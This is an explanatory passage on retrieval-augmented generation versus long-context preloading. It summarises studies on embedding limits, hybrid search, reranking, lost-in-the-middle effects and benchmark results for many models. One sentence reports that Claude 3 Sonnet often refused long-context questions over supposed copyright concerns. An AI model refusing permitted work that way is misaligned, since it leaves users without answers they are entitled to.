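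The lists were often incomplete. The team added a sentence to the NoLiMa text explaining that brandade contains fish, so that a full citation needed two lines. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the line about the character 65% of the time and the line about the food only 21% of the time. GPT-5 cited both kinds more than 95% of the time. A missing citation doesn't prove that the model overlooked the line, since it may have already known about brandade. But a reader checking the answer would still lack one of the two lines needed to support it.

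GPT-5 did worse on real news. Given the full articles, it answered 86% of the MultiHop-RAG questions correctly, but it both answered correctly and cited every needed line for only 28%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 82% and 8%. GPT-5 scored higher on the combined measure, 34%, when given just four retrieved chunks, but that test was apparently easier. The chunks contained all the needed facts for only 14% of the questions, and the grading apparently didn't require citations for facts the retriever had missed.

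Finally, the team replaced the true sentence about food with a false one, such as a claim that falafel contains minced lamb. The models were still supposed to rely on the text, and correctness meant being faithful to it, so a factually true answer could be marked wrong. Average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 69.2%, and the share of answers that were both correct and fully cited fell from 49.9% to 44.0%. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash changed little, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost about 16 points of accuracy.

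### A limit on single embeddings

Some researchers suspect that embedding search has a deeper flaw than lost titles. An ordinary retriever represents each chunk as one list of numbers. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that lists of a given length can't produce every possible set of search results.

For example, if each chunk is represented by a vector of two numbers with length one, the chunks are points on a circle, and the two closest to any question are always neighbours. The handbook's 200 chunks form 19,900 possible pairs, but only 200 of those pairs are neighbours. If the rule on unused leave and the exception for part-time staff are on opposite sides of the circle, they can't be the two closest chunks to any question.

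Longer lists allow more combinations. Suppose there are $n$ documents, and for every set of $k$ documents there has to be a question that scores each of them higher than all the others by at least $2\gamma$. The vectors for two different questions must then be at least $2\gamma$ apart, and only so many points that far apart fit on a sphere in $d$ dimensions. This gives

$$\binom{n}{k} \le \left(1+\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^d, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d \ge \frac{\log\binom{n}{k}}{\log(1+1/\gamma)}$$

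With a million documents and $\gamma = 0.1$, each embedding needs at least 12 numbers to return any pair of documents, 425 to return any set of 100, and 3,296 to return any set of 1,000. The largest embeddings used in research have about 4,096. The theorem therefore constrains searches that must return hundreds of documents in any combination, but it barely constrains searches for a question that needs two facts.

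Weller and colleagues also built a test called LIMIT. It has 50,000 short descriptions of people and the things they like, and 1,000 questions of the form "who likes X?" Exactly two descriptions answer each question. The answers all come from the same 46 people, and the questions cover nearly every possible pair of them.

A person could do this task easily with a search box, but the best embedding models struggled to find even 20% of the right descriptions in their top 100 results. On a smaller version with only the 46 relevant people, the best model found less than 60% in its top two. With all 46 descriptions from this smaller collection and all 1,000 questions preloaded in its prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every question correctly.

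### Whether the limit explains the failures

The theorem alone can't explain LIMIT's results. When Weller's team ignored language and let a computer place the vectors freely, 12 numbers per vector were enough for the 46-person version, while the models that failed used up to 4,096.

Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, calculated how many dimensions embeddings need when each query has $k$ relevant documents in a collection of $n$. For nearly the widest possible gap between the scores of relevant and irrelevant documents, the number grows roughly as $k \log(n/k)$, so doubling the collection adds only a little. If any gap will do, however small, $2k+1$ dimensions are enough for a collection of any size, or five dimensions when each query has two relevant documents. Such small gaps are fragile, though, and *There is No Theoretical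 Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) describes a later result that the required dimension again depends on the collection's size when the numbers are stored with limited precision.

The harder part seems to be turning questions into vectors. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, left the document embeddings unchanged and used the known answers to calculate a good vector for each question. On nearly all of their 20 datasets, these vectors would have found at least 95% of the right documents. Real embedding models rarely found more than 50% and often found less than 25%.

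Since the calculation used the answers, it shows only that good question vectors exist, not that a model can be trained to produce them. On the BRIGHT test, a trained Qwen model found 98% of the right documents for its training questions and 25% for new ones. Wikum and colleagues constructed an artificial task for which a small network could produce perfect question vectors, but a broad class of training methods would take exponentially many steps to learn them. Nobody has shown that ordinary questions are hard for the same reason.

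One way around the problem is to keep several embeddings for each chunk, typically one per token. The retriever then matches each token of the question with its closest token in the chunk and adds up the scores:

$$\text{score}(q,c) = \sum_i \max_j\, q_i \cdot c_j$$

After training, a model of this kind found 99.8% of the right descriptions for new LIMIT questions, compared with 6.8% for the Qwen model. Garg and Shiragur prove in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) that for some collections, a single embedding per document would have to be exponentially large, while several small ones are enough. Using several embeddings per document takes more storage. The handbook would need about 60,000 embeddings instead of 200, though each can be shorter.

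Single embeddings can also fail on specialist collections because the passages are so similar. *FormBench* (2026) tests searches for passages in patents on chemical formulations. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, the model from the MultiHop-RAG test, ranked the right passage first for only 0.3% of questions. Its embeddings captured the passages' shared topic, formulation chemistry, but gave them very similar scores. Open models ranked passages considerably better after further training on such text.

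### Adding keyword search

The keyword method BM25 scored almost perfectly on LIMIT because the questions repeat the exact words of the descriptions. When Weller's team replaced those words with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score on the small version dropped by more than 89%, and a Qwen embedding model's score dropped by 39%.

Since the two methods miss different things, many systems run both and merge the results, which is called hybrid retrieval. A common formula gives document $d$ the score

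$$\text{score}(d) = \sum_i \frac{1}{60 + r_i(d)}$$

where $r_i(d)$ is its rank in list $i$. A chunk that comes first in the keyword list and 40th in the embedding list gets $1/61 + 1/100 \approx 0.026$. One that comes tenth in both gets $2/70 \approx 0.029$ and ends up ahead.

*From BM25 to Corrective RAG* (Akarsu, Karaman and Mierbach, 2026) compared ten retrieval methods on 23,088 questions about 7,318 financial documents. Each question had one correct document, and the embedding model was again text-embedding-3-large.

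| Method | Right document in the top five |
|---|---|
| Embeddings | 58.7% |
| BM25 | 64.4% |
| Hybrid | 69.5% |
| Hybrid, with a summary added to each document | 71.7% |
| Hybrid, then reranked | 81.6% |

Keyword search beat embeddings here, probably because company names and accounting terms appear word for word in both questions and documents. Adding a short summary that names the company and the period gave a small further gain, for the same reason that titles helped with the research papers. In another popular technique, a language model writes a made-up answer and the system searches for text resembling it. This lowered the success rate to 54.4%, apparently because the invented figures steered the search to the wrong text.

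Hybrid retrieval also did best on the multi-hop questions in *StratRAG* (2026), where its top five results included 90.5% of the needed documents, against 86.0% for embeddings and 81.5% for BM25. A random ranking found 33%, which implies that each search covered only about 15 documents. In a similarly small search in *AB-RAG* (2026), however, embeddings alone found 92.9% and the hybrid found 88.2%, because BM25 was much weaker and made the combined ranking worse.

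### Reranking the candidates

The largest gain in Akarsu and colleagues' comparison came from reranking. A first search picks 50 candidates, then a slower model reads each one together with the question and scores it again. An ordinary embedding of a chunk can't take the question into account, because the software computes it before anyone asks the question. In a separate run, raising the number of candidates from 50 to 100 increased the success rate from 82.6% to 88.8%.

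With 20 candidates the figure was only 45.8%, which Akarsu and colleagues attributed to missing documents. Missing documents can't be the main reason, because the hybrid search had the right document in its top 20 for 87.7% of questions. Something else probably went wrong in that run.

Better retrieval improved the answers, but by less than the search results might suggest. GPT-4.1 mini answered 25.1% of questions correctly with BM25, 28.2% with the hybrid and 35.0% when given the right document. The newer GPT-5.4 reached only 40.3% with the right document. An earlier study of the same questions reported 72 to 79% under that condition, so the prompt or the grading here may have been unusually strict. The team didn't measure answer accuracy after reranking.

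The best evidence on questions that need two facts comes from Banerjee and colleagues' NoLiMa text. They counted how many lines a system had to retrieve to get all the evidence in every test case. At a million characters, the text had 5,671 lines.

| | One-step questions | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 307 lines | 1,061 lines |
| Embeddings | 104 lines | 920 lines |
| Embeddings, then reranked | 1 line | 149 lines |

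Reranking fully solved the one-step questions. For the two-step questions, it cut the text the model had to read from about 217,000 characters to 21,000, but that is still 149 lines, far more than most systems retrieve. A reranker usually scores each passage separately against the question, so it too has trouble identifying the FitBand sentence as relevant until the company in Mumbai is known.

Reranking gave a smaller but useful gain on a more typical multi-hop task. In *AB-RAG*, it raised the share of needed passages that ranked in the top five from 79.8% to 86.6% in a search of several thousand Wikipedia passages.

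### Searching again

With agentic search, the system could learn that Himalaya Inc. is in Mumbai and then look for the company's products. *Dissecting Agentic RAG* (2026) tested this with a small model on two-step questions from HotpotQA. Most questions needed only two rounds of searching, and stopping after two or three barely reduced accuracy. Splitting the question into parts and reranking the results each helped. Hybrid search on every query worked better than rules that chose between keywords and embeddings for each one.

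The gains from repeated search depend on the task. It helped a great deal in the agentic results on BRIGHT. *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026) compared five systems at a scientific facility. The one that searched repeatedly had the highest recall in both the top five and top ten results, but the differences were too small to rule out chance.

Akarsu and colleagues' version lowered the success rate from 69.5% with hybrid search alone to 65.8%. A language model checked the top five hybrid results and, if none looked clearly relevant, rewrote the question and searched again. It did this for 63% of questions, although the right document was missing from the first five results for only about 30%. At least half of the extra searches were therefore unnecessary, and some evidently replaced good results with worse ones.

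## Does a model use everything in a long context?

Preloading the handbook avoids search errors, because the exception for part-time staff is certain to be in the prompt. The model may still ignore the exception and answer "five days", because its answer depends on attention picking out the right sentence, which is harder in a longer text.

Attention weights add up to one, so every extra token in the context takes a share. Suppose the evidence is a single token with a score of 8, and the $n$ other tokens all score 0. The evidence then gets a weight of

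$$w = \frac{e^{8}}{e^{8}+n}$$

With five retrieved chunks, $n$ is 1,500 and the evidence gets 67% of the attention. With the full handbook, $n$ is 60,000 and the evidence gets 5%. To return to 67%, the evidence's score would have to rise by another 3.7 points, because $n$ is 40 times larger and $\ln 40 \approx 3.7$.

Text that resembles the evidence draws much more attention away from it than unrelated text does. In the handbook, this might be a rule on carrying over unused overtime. A token with a score of 7 gets about 1,100 times the weight of one that scores 0, so ten such tokens take as much attention as about 11,000 unrelated ones. Real models compare tokens in many layers, with different queries each time, so they can recover from one poor comparison. The calculation only illustrates why more text, especially more similar text, makes the task harder.

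### Evidence in the middle

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) showed that the position of the evidence also affects accuracy. The researchers used 2,655 questions from Natural Questions, each with one Wikipedia passage that contained the answer and 9 to 29 others that a retriever had ranked highly but that didn't contain it. They varied the position of the passage with the answer. The table shows accuracy with 20 passages.

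| Position of the right passage | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% |
| Claude 1.3 | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 56.1% with no passages, slightly better than when the answer was in the middle of the 20 passages. With only the passage containing the answer, it scored 88.3%. The 20 passages totaled about 2,900 tokens, less than a twentieth of the handbook's length.

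Some models of the time couldn't reliably look up exact text. Liu and colleagues gave models a long list of paired random identifiers and asked for the partner of one identifier. Claude 1.3 did this almost perfectly, but GPT-3.5-Turbo often missed pairs in the middle of the list. Putting the question both before and after the list nearly solved the lookup task but hardly changed the results with Wikipedia passages. Putting each question before a handbook would also prevent an operator from reusing a cached copy of the handbook.

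Training probably causes part of the problem. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) suggests that models had too few training examples in which the important text could be anywhere in the context. To correct this, the researchers trained a small Mistral model on questions about passages of around 128 tokens, placed within texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. After this training, it lost much less information from the middle of the context.

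The format of the text can also change which parts of the context a model attends to. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Long-Context Reasoning with Contextual Normalization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured attention in two models during a lookup task like the one above. A Qwen model's attention peaked at the beginning and end with plain text, but was more even with hyphenated identifiers. A Llama 2 model showed the opposite pattern. Replacing the hyphens with ampersands cut the average accuracy of that model's chat version from 81.0% to 10.2%. Weaker use of the middle of a context therefore isn't a fixed property of transformers, though both models were old and small, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

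### When more passages make answers worse

In *Long Context RAG Performance of Large Language Models*, Leng, Havens and colleagues (2024) at the software company Databricks varied the amount of retrieved text instead of its position. They tested 20 models on questions about product documentation, company filings and Wikipedia. A retriever supplied 512-token chunks until the context reached a set length between 2,000 and 128,000 tokens.

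For most models, accuracy rose at first and then fell as the context grew. Llama 3.1 405B got worse beyond 32,000 tokens and a version of GPT-4 beyond 64,000. The best models of the time, including o1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, improved or held steady up to about 100,000. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored well below o1 and GPT-4o but stayed consistent up to 2 million tokens.

A rise followed by a fall is what we would expect if more text helps the retriever but hinders the model. With $k$ chunks, accuracy is roughly

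$$A(k) \approx R(k)\,U(k)$$

where $R(k)$ is the share of questions for which the chunks contain the evidence, and $U(k)$ is the share of those that the model answers correctly. Suppose that going from 10 chunks to 50 raises $R$ from 0.80 to 0.95 but lowers $U$ from 0.90 to 0.70. Accuracy then falls from 72% to about 67%, even though the evidence is there more often.

Some failures had little to do with finding evidence. In long contexts, DBRX, Databricks's own model, often summarized the passages instead of answering, and Mixtral produced repeated or random text. Claude 3 Sonnet often refused to answer over supposed copyright problems. Leng and colleagues suspect this happened because developers had mainly used short prompts to teach the models how to behave.

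Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2024) found in *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG* that a better retriever can make the decline steeper. They compared BM25 with an embedding model called e5. On Natural Questions, recall in the top 40 passages was 0.90 with e5 and 0.73 with BM25. As they added passages from e5, the accuracy of all four language models they tested rose and then levelled off or fell sharply. With BM25, it mostly kept rising or fell only slightly.

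To find out why, the team gave models one passage that contained the answer and a growing number that didn't. The passages without the answer were either retrieved by different retrievers or chosen at random. Those from e5 did more harm than those from BM25. Gemini 1.5 Pro performed well with random passages but not with retrieved ones.

This fits Dai and colleagues' point about near misses. For the question about unused leave, a good retriever's wrong chunks might cover the yearly allowance or the rules for parental leave, each of which would give a number of days. A single preloaded handbook contains few such passages, but preloading the handbooks for 2024, 2025 and 2026 together would give the model near misses for almost every rule.

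Jin and colleagues also tried to make use of the weak middle by putting the best passages at the two ends. If the retriever ranks $k$ passages, the one with rank $i$ goes to position

$$\text{position}(i) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{i+1}{2} & \text{if } i \text{ is odd} \\[2mm] k+1-\dfrac{i}{2} & \text{if } i \text{ is even} \end{cases}$$

Five passages end up in the order 1, 3, 5, 4, 2. This reordering made little difference with a few passages but clearly helped with many. It relies on the model using the middle of its context less well than the ends, so it may not help a model that uses all parts equally well.

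### Evidence that shares no words with the question

Many long-context tests hide a sentence in a long text and ask about it in nearly the same words, so a model can pass these needle-in-a-haystack tests by matching words. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes most of the shared words. For example, one question is who can't eat brandade, and the relevant sentence says that someone is vegan. To find that sentence, the model has to know that brandade contains fish and that vegans don't eat fish.

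The team placed each hidden sentence at 26 positions in texts of up to 32,000 tokens. A model's base score is its accuracy on texts of up to 1,000 tokens. Its "effective length" is the longest text on which it keeps at least 85% of that score. The table includes some models the team added after the paper came out.

| | Claimed window | Effective length | Base score | Score at 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
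| GPT-4.1 | 1 million | 16,000 | 97.0% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4o | 128,000 | 8,000 | 99.3% | 69.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | 1 million | 2,000 | 94.4% | 48.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 128,000 | 2,000 | 97.3% | 42.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 200,000 | 4,000 | 87.6% | 29.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 10 million | 1,000 | 81.7% | 21.6% |

All six models could make the connection in a short text, so the losses come from the longer input. Modarressi and colleagues think that without matching words, attention has trouble locating the relevant sentence. The size of a model's context window did not reliably predict its score, since Llama 4 Scout had by far the largest window and the lowest score. At 128,000 tokens, GPT-4.1 fell to 64.7% and GPT-4o to 56.0%.

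Reasoning before answering helped, but scores still fell as the texts got longer. On the ten hardest combinations of question and hidden sentence, o1 scored 99.9% with short texts and 31.1% at 32,000 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell less, from 99.1% to 58.6%. Asking Llama 3.3 to think step by step nearly doubled its score at 16,000 tokens, from 16.7% to 31.8%, but raised it by only about one percentage point at 32,000 tokens.

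Banerjee and colleagues adapted two of NoLiMa's groups of hidden sentences to texts of up to a million characters. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash still answered most of the brandade questions at that length.

Small models still do badly with long contexts. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B's score on the NoLiMa benchmark fell from 30.6% at 4,000 tokens to 4.0% at 32,000. On an ordinary question-answering task, the same model fell only from 85.2% to 75.4%. The paper's proposed method raised a larger Qwen model's NoLiMa score at 32,000 tokens from 17.2% to 29.1%, which is still low. An operator who runs a small model to save money therefore has more reason to keep the context short.

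### Length without distraction

A model might find all the evidence in a long text and still answer worse than it would with a short one. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, using short problems in arithmetic, general knowledge and coding. They inserted up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays between each problem's evidence and its question. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the evidence and the question exactly.

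With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, but its accuracy in answering them dropped by 24.2 points, so it was worse at using text that it could still find.

The essays might have distracted the model, so the team replaced them with blank spaces. Accuracy still dropped, by as much as 48 points for Llama when it had to add three numbers from a list of 50. Finally, the team blocked attention to the filler, so the model could attend only to the evidence and the question, as in the short version, but with 30,000 positions between them.

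| | Llama, no gap | Llama, 30,000-token gap | Mistral, no gap | Mistral, 30,000-token gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three numbers | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| School mathematics | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| General knowledge | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Coding | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

The way these models represent position offers a partial explanation. They rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so the score for two tokens depends on how far apart they are:

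$$\text{score}(t,i) = q_t^{\top} R_{t-i}\, k_i$$

Here $R_{t-i}$ is the rotation for a distance of $t-i$ tokens. Training data contains fewer examples of long distances than of short ones. A training text of 8,000 tokens contains 7,999 pairs of neighbouring tokens but only 1,000 pairs that are 7,000 tokens apart. Du and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes the problem to a bias of this kind.

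Distance can't be the whole explanation, however. When the spaces came first and the evidence came right before the question, accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral. Blocking attention may also cause its own problems, because models don't normally see such gaps in training. Llama's coding score fell by 50 points with blocked filler but by 19.4 with spaces.

Stronger models lost much less. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on school mathematics, 1.0 on general knowledge and none on adding numbers. Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on school mathematics. A Claude model apparently lost 67.6 points on general knowledge, but the paper reports identical figures for that model on two unrelated tasks, so at least some of them look like a copying error. The team also didn't run the recitation test on these three models, so we can't tell whether they had found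 all the evidence when they answered wrongly.

One proposed remedy is to have the model copy out the relevant text, then answer from that copy in a new, short prompt. With about 26,000 tokens of essays in the original prompt, this raised Mistral's score on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained at most 4 points on a question-answering test. The method is a kind of retrieval in which the model does the searching. It works with a cached handbook, since the first step can use the cache, but it requires a second call to the model and fails if the copy leaves out a relevant exception.

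### Scores in 2026

The strongest models can now find a single fact in a long context almost every time. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. On recall tasks, where the answer is stated in the text, these three and two other commercial models scored nearly perfectly with inputs of 512,000 tokens. The tasks included looking up paired identifiers, as in the 2023 tests. Scores this high rule out a large drop in accuracy for facts in the middle of the input, at least when the text matches the question literally.

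On harder tests, models still score lower as the text gets longer. The next table gives scores for Gemma 4 31B, one of the better open models in the study.

| | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| MRCR | 91.1 | 73.8 | 71.7 | 64.7 | 62.8 |
| GraphWalks | 75.1 | 77.1 | 76.7 | 70.0 | 42.7 |

*TrajLong* (2026) describes MRCR as a test in which the model must reproduce the reply to one of several similar requests in a long conversation. The other replies closely resemble the correct one, so the falling scores suggest that the problem Jin and colleagues found in 2024 persists, at least in open models. GraphWalks gives the model a long list of one-way links between points. Depending on the question, the model must identify the points that link directly to a given point or those that can be reached from it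 in a number of steps.

Gemma's score drops at 128,000 tokens even though its window holds 256,000, so a lack of space doesn't explain the drop. Qwen3.5-35B showed no such drop, scoring 78.3 on GraphWalks at both 8,000 and 128,000 tokens.

In Anthropic's own tests, Claude Mythos 5, a model from June 2026, could still answer questions about direct links in a million tokens of text, but it became noticeably worse at following links step by step. According to the website Agentpedia, it scored 97.5 on the direct questions at a million tokens. On the step-by-step questions, it scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million, while Opus 4.8 fell from 85.9 to 68.1. jc-aiwiki's *claude fable 5 mythos 5* notes that the Mythos scores are averages over five runs at maximum reasoning effort, so scores might be lower with less effort.

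*GraphNIAH* (2026), another test of reasoning over linked facts, found that context length had smaller effects. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 71% at 200,000 tokens, 64% at 500,000 and 60% at 922,000, while GPT-5.6 Luna stayed between 38% and 44%. Neither change was statistically significant. Luna's low score at every length suggests that its main difficulty was the reasoning itself. The type of filler (essays, computer code or Wikipedia text) also made no clear difference.

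### Combining many facts

The most severe failures in the LEAPS study came when the answer depended on every relevant line. In one task, balls lie under cups on 100 tables, and the model reads a long list of cup swaps, then has to say where the balls on one table are. If each swap takes about 15 tokens, an input of 128,000 tokens contains about 8,500 swaps, or about 85 for that table. A model that handled each swap correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 85 right in 43% of cases, since $0.99^{85} \approx 0.43$. At 512,000 tokens, with about 340 swaps for that table, it would get them all right in 3% of cases.

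Yen and colleagues call this state tracking, and their other tasks of this kind include following changes to a software project. At 512,000 tokens, the commercial models often did no better than simple guessing strategies on three of the six tasks.

The decline begins at much shorter lengths. The team converted each score to the number of standard deviations above the mean for all models and lengths, then averaged the six tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 2.07 at 8,000 tokens to 1.28 at 128,000, Claude Opus 4.8 from 2.04 to 0.82, and Gemini 3.5 Flash from 2.04 to 0.52. At 128,000 tokens, all three still scored well above the guessing strategies (−0.16 and −0.40).

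More reasoning didn't solve the problem for the open models. Raising their output limit from 8,000 tokens to 16,000 sometimes helped, but raising it to 32,000 helped little more. One Qwen model tried to write out every swap and ran out of tokens before it could answer.

These results are probably worse than an operator would see in practice. The team told the models not to use code, although a short program could track the cups perfectly. They ran the commercial models at medium reasoning effort, and newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have come out since.

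Questions about documents can still require this kind of tracking, and a program can't always do it for the model. Suppose the company never reissues its handbook but adds an amendment every month, and some amendments change or cancel earlier ones. To give the current limit on unused leave, the model has to find every amendment that affects it and apply them in the right order. Five retrieved chunks might not include them all. The preloaded text would include them, but the answer would still be wrong if the model missed one cancellation. By contrast, the original question about unused leave needs only the five-day limit and the exception for part-time staff. If both mention unused leave in plain words, the strongest current models should usually find and combine them, even in the middle of 60,000 tokens.

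## Which approach gives more correct answers in direct comparisons?

Since 2023, researchers have tested whether retrieval or preloading gives more correct answers and have often reached opposite conclusions. Retrieval fails when the search misses needed information, and preloading fails when the model misreads a long text. A short calculation shows how both conclusions could be right.

### A simple error model

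Let $R$ be the share of questions for which the retriever finds all the evidence. Let $e_1$ be the model's error rate when it has that evidence in a short prompt, and $e_0$ its error rate when some of the evidence is missing. A retrieval system's overall error rate is then

$$E = R\,e_1 + (1-R)\,e_0$$

The error rate when retrieval misses the needed passage, $e_0$, is usually below 100% because a model can guess or remember an answer. Suppose $e_0$ is 50% and the error rate when retrieval finds the passage, $e_1$, is 5%. With 80% recall, the retrieval system gets $0.8 \times 5 + 0.2 \times 50 = 14\%$ of questions wrong. With 95% recall, it gets 7.25% wrong. A preloaded system with a 10% error rate would be more accurate than the retrieval system at 80% recall but less accurate than it at 95%.

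If $e_L$ is the error rate with the full text, the two methods tie when recall is

$$R^* = \frac{e_0 - e_L}{e_0 - e_1} = \frac{50-10}{50-5} \approx 89\%$$

This threshold would fall to 56% for a model with a 25% error rate on long texts and rise to 98% for one with a 6% error rate. If a model answers as accurately from the full text as from a short prompt, retrieval can at best match the full text's accuracy. The same retriever can therefore produce more correct answers than the full text with one model and fewer with another.

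Retrieving more chunks can raise both $R$ and $e_1$, so an experiment that uses only one number of chunks may not compare preloading with the best version of retrieval.

### Short context windows

The early results come from models that could hold only a few pages. In *Retrieval Meets Long Context Large Language Models*, Xu, Ping and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 2 70B further to extend its window from 4,000 tokens to 16,000 or 32,000. They used seven sets of documents with average lengths between 4,900 and 85,000 tokens, and cut off whatever didn't fit. The retriever supplied five 300-word chunks, totaling about 2,000 tokens.

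| Context window | As much text as fits | Five chunks |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 31.6 | 36.0 |
| 16,000 tokens | 36.8 | 37.2 |
| 32,000 tokens | 37.4 | 39.6 |

These scores average several measures, so they aren't percentages of correct answers. Retrieval scored higher in every row, and the smallest window with retrieval scored nearly as high as a window four times its size without retrieval.

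Missing text explains much of the gap in the first row but not all of the gap in the last row. The multi-hop questions in MuSiQue come with about 16,000 tokens of text each, which normally fit in the largest window, yet Llama 2 70B scored 26.7 with five chunks and 19.1 with the full text. On QuALITY, where the texts average only 6,600 tokens, the model scored higher with the full text, 73.8 to 69.6. It apparently handled 6,600 tokens much better than 16,000.

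### The disagreement of 2024

By 2024, models with windows of 128,000 tokens or more had changed the comparison. *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?*, the Google DeepMind and University of Michigan study that introduced Self-Route, tested three models on nine sets of questions. These are the average scores:

| | Full text | Five chunks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 49.7 | 37.3 | 12.4 |
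| GPT-4o | 48.7 | 32.6 | 16.1 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 32.1 | 30.3 | 1.7 |

The paper's text gives smaller differences for the first two models, 7.6 and 13.1 points, and a larger one for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 3.6 points. Those figures match averages over only seven of the nine sets, so the figures above, from the paper's results table, are a better summary. The other two sets contain questions about novels of roughly 150,000 words. Gemini's largest gains from using full text instead of retrieval were on these two sets, including 85.6% against 51.1% on multiple-choice questions. GPT-3.5-Turbo did better with retrieval on both, since its 16,000-token window could hold only a small part of a novel.

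Later that year, Yu, Xu and Akkiraju (2024), in *In Defense of RAG in the Era of Long-Context Language Models*, got the opposite result on the same novels. They retrieved far more text and arranged the chunks in the order they appear in the book, whereas a standard system puts the best match first. If the best matches are chunks 90, 12 and 47, in that order, the model reads 12, 47, 90.

The table shows their results with Llama 3.1 70B, along with the full-text scores they took from the earlier study.

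| | Tokens read | Open questions (F1) | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, full text | 117,000 | 34.26 | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, retrieval | 16,000 | 44.43 | 84.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, retrieval | 24,000 | 45.45 | 88.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, retrieval | 48,000 | 47.25 | 85.6% |
| GPT-4o, full text | 117,000 | 32.36 | 78.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, full text | about 190,000 | 43.08 | 85.6% |

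Three differences between the studies explain much of the conflict.

The Google DeepMind team gave its models about 1,500 retrieved words, or 1% of a novel, while Yu and colleagues gave theirs up to a quarter of a novel. Retrieving more text also helped in the Google DeepMind study. On the seven sets with shorter documents, Gemini scored 37.9 with five chunks, 41.2 with ten and 44.1 with 50, which was nearly the whole text. It scored 45.5 with the full text. Using a different embedding model raised Gemini's average over all nine sets only slightly, from 37.3 to 38.1.

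Llama did better with many retrieved chunks when they were in document order than when they were sorted by similarity. It scored 44.43 rather than 38.40 with 128 chunks, and answered 88.7% rather than 81.2% of the multiple-choice questions correctly with 192. With eight chunks, the order made little difference. A benefit from document order makes sense for novels, where a reader has to know what happened first. In a handbook, document order would put an exception back after the rule it modifies, if the retriever found both.

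Whole novels fit in Gemini 1.5 Pro's context window but not in Llama's or GPT-4o's. The "full text" given to Llama and GPT-4o averaged 117,000 tokens and left out about two fifths of the novel, while the retriever could search all of it.

When one of these novels is too long for the model, the usual procedure removes the middle. In *LaRA*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead split each book into parts that fit, asked a small Qwen model to answer from each part or decline, and took a vote. The model's multiple-choice score rose from 67.7% to 87.9%, compared with 76.0% for GPT-4o using the shortened books. Some of Llama's 13-point gain from retrieval therefore probably came from being able to search the removed pages.

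They also found that F1, which measures shared words, is a poor guide to correctness here. In their example the accepted answer is "Allyson Kalia", and a model correctly replies "Allyson Kalia is convicted of the murder of Kiran's younger brother, Rosetta." Both accepted words appear, so recall is 1, but only two of the reply's 12 words match, so precision is 1/6. That gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \frac{1}{6} \times 1}{\frac{1}{6} + 1} \approx 0.29$$

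When a language model graded answers to the same open questions for meaning, GPT-4o's score rose from 31.5 to 82.9 and the small Qwen model's rose from 20.3 to 78.1, narrowing the gap between them from about 11 points to about five.

Llama with retrieval beat Gemini with whole novels by about four F1 points on the open questions and, at its best setting, by three percentage points (about seven questions) on multiple choice. But these are different models, and neither study compared retrieving a large amount of text with supplying a complete novel in the same model. The 2024 dispute therefore doesn't show which method is better when both are done well.

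### Equal token budgets

*Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* tests the effects of token budget and order more cleanly. The Stanford team used the same multiple-choice questions about novels and gave each retrieval method the same number of tokens.

One of the methods, RAPTOR, groups similar chunks and has a model summarize each group, then repeats the process on the summaries. The retriever can return either summaries or original chunks. The answers came from GPT-4o.

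| Token budget | Similarity order | Document order | RAPTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 76.2% | 75.6% | 73.8% |
| 5,000 | 82.6% | 85.9% | 79.0% |
| 10,000 | 86.0% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 30,000 | 87.8% | 93.1% | 85.0% |
| 40,000 | 86.6% | 91.9% | 85.9% |

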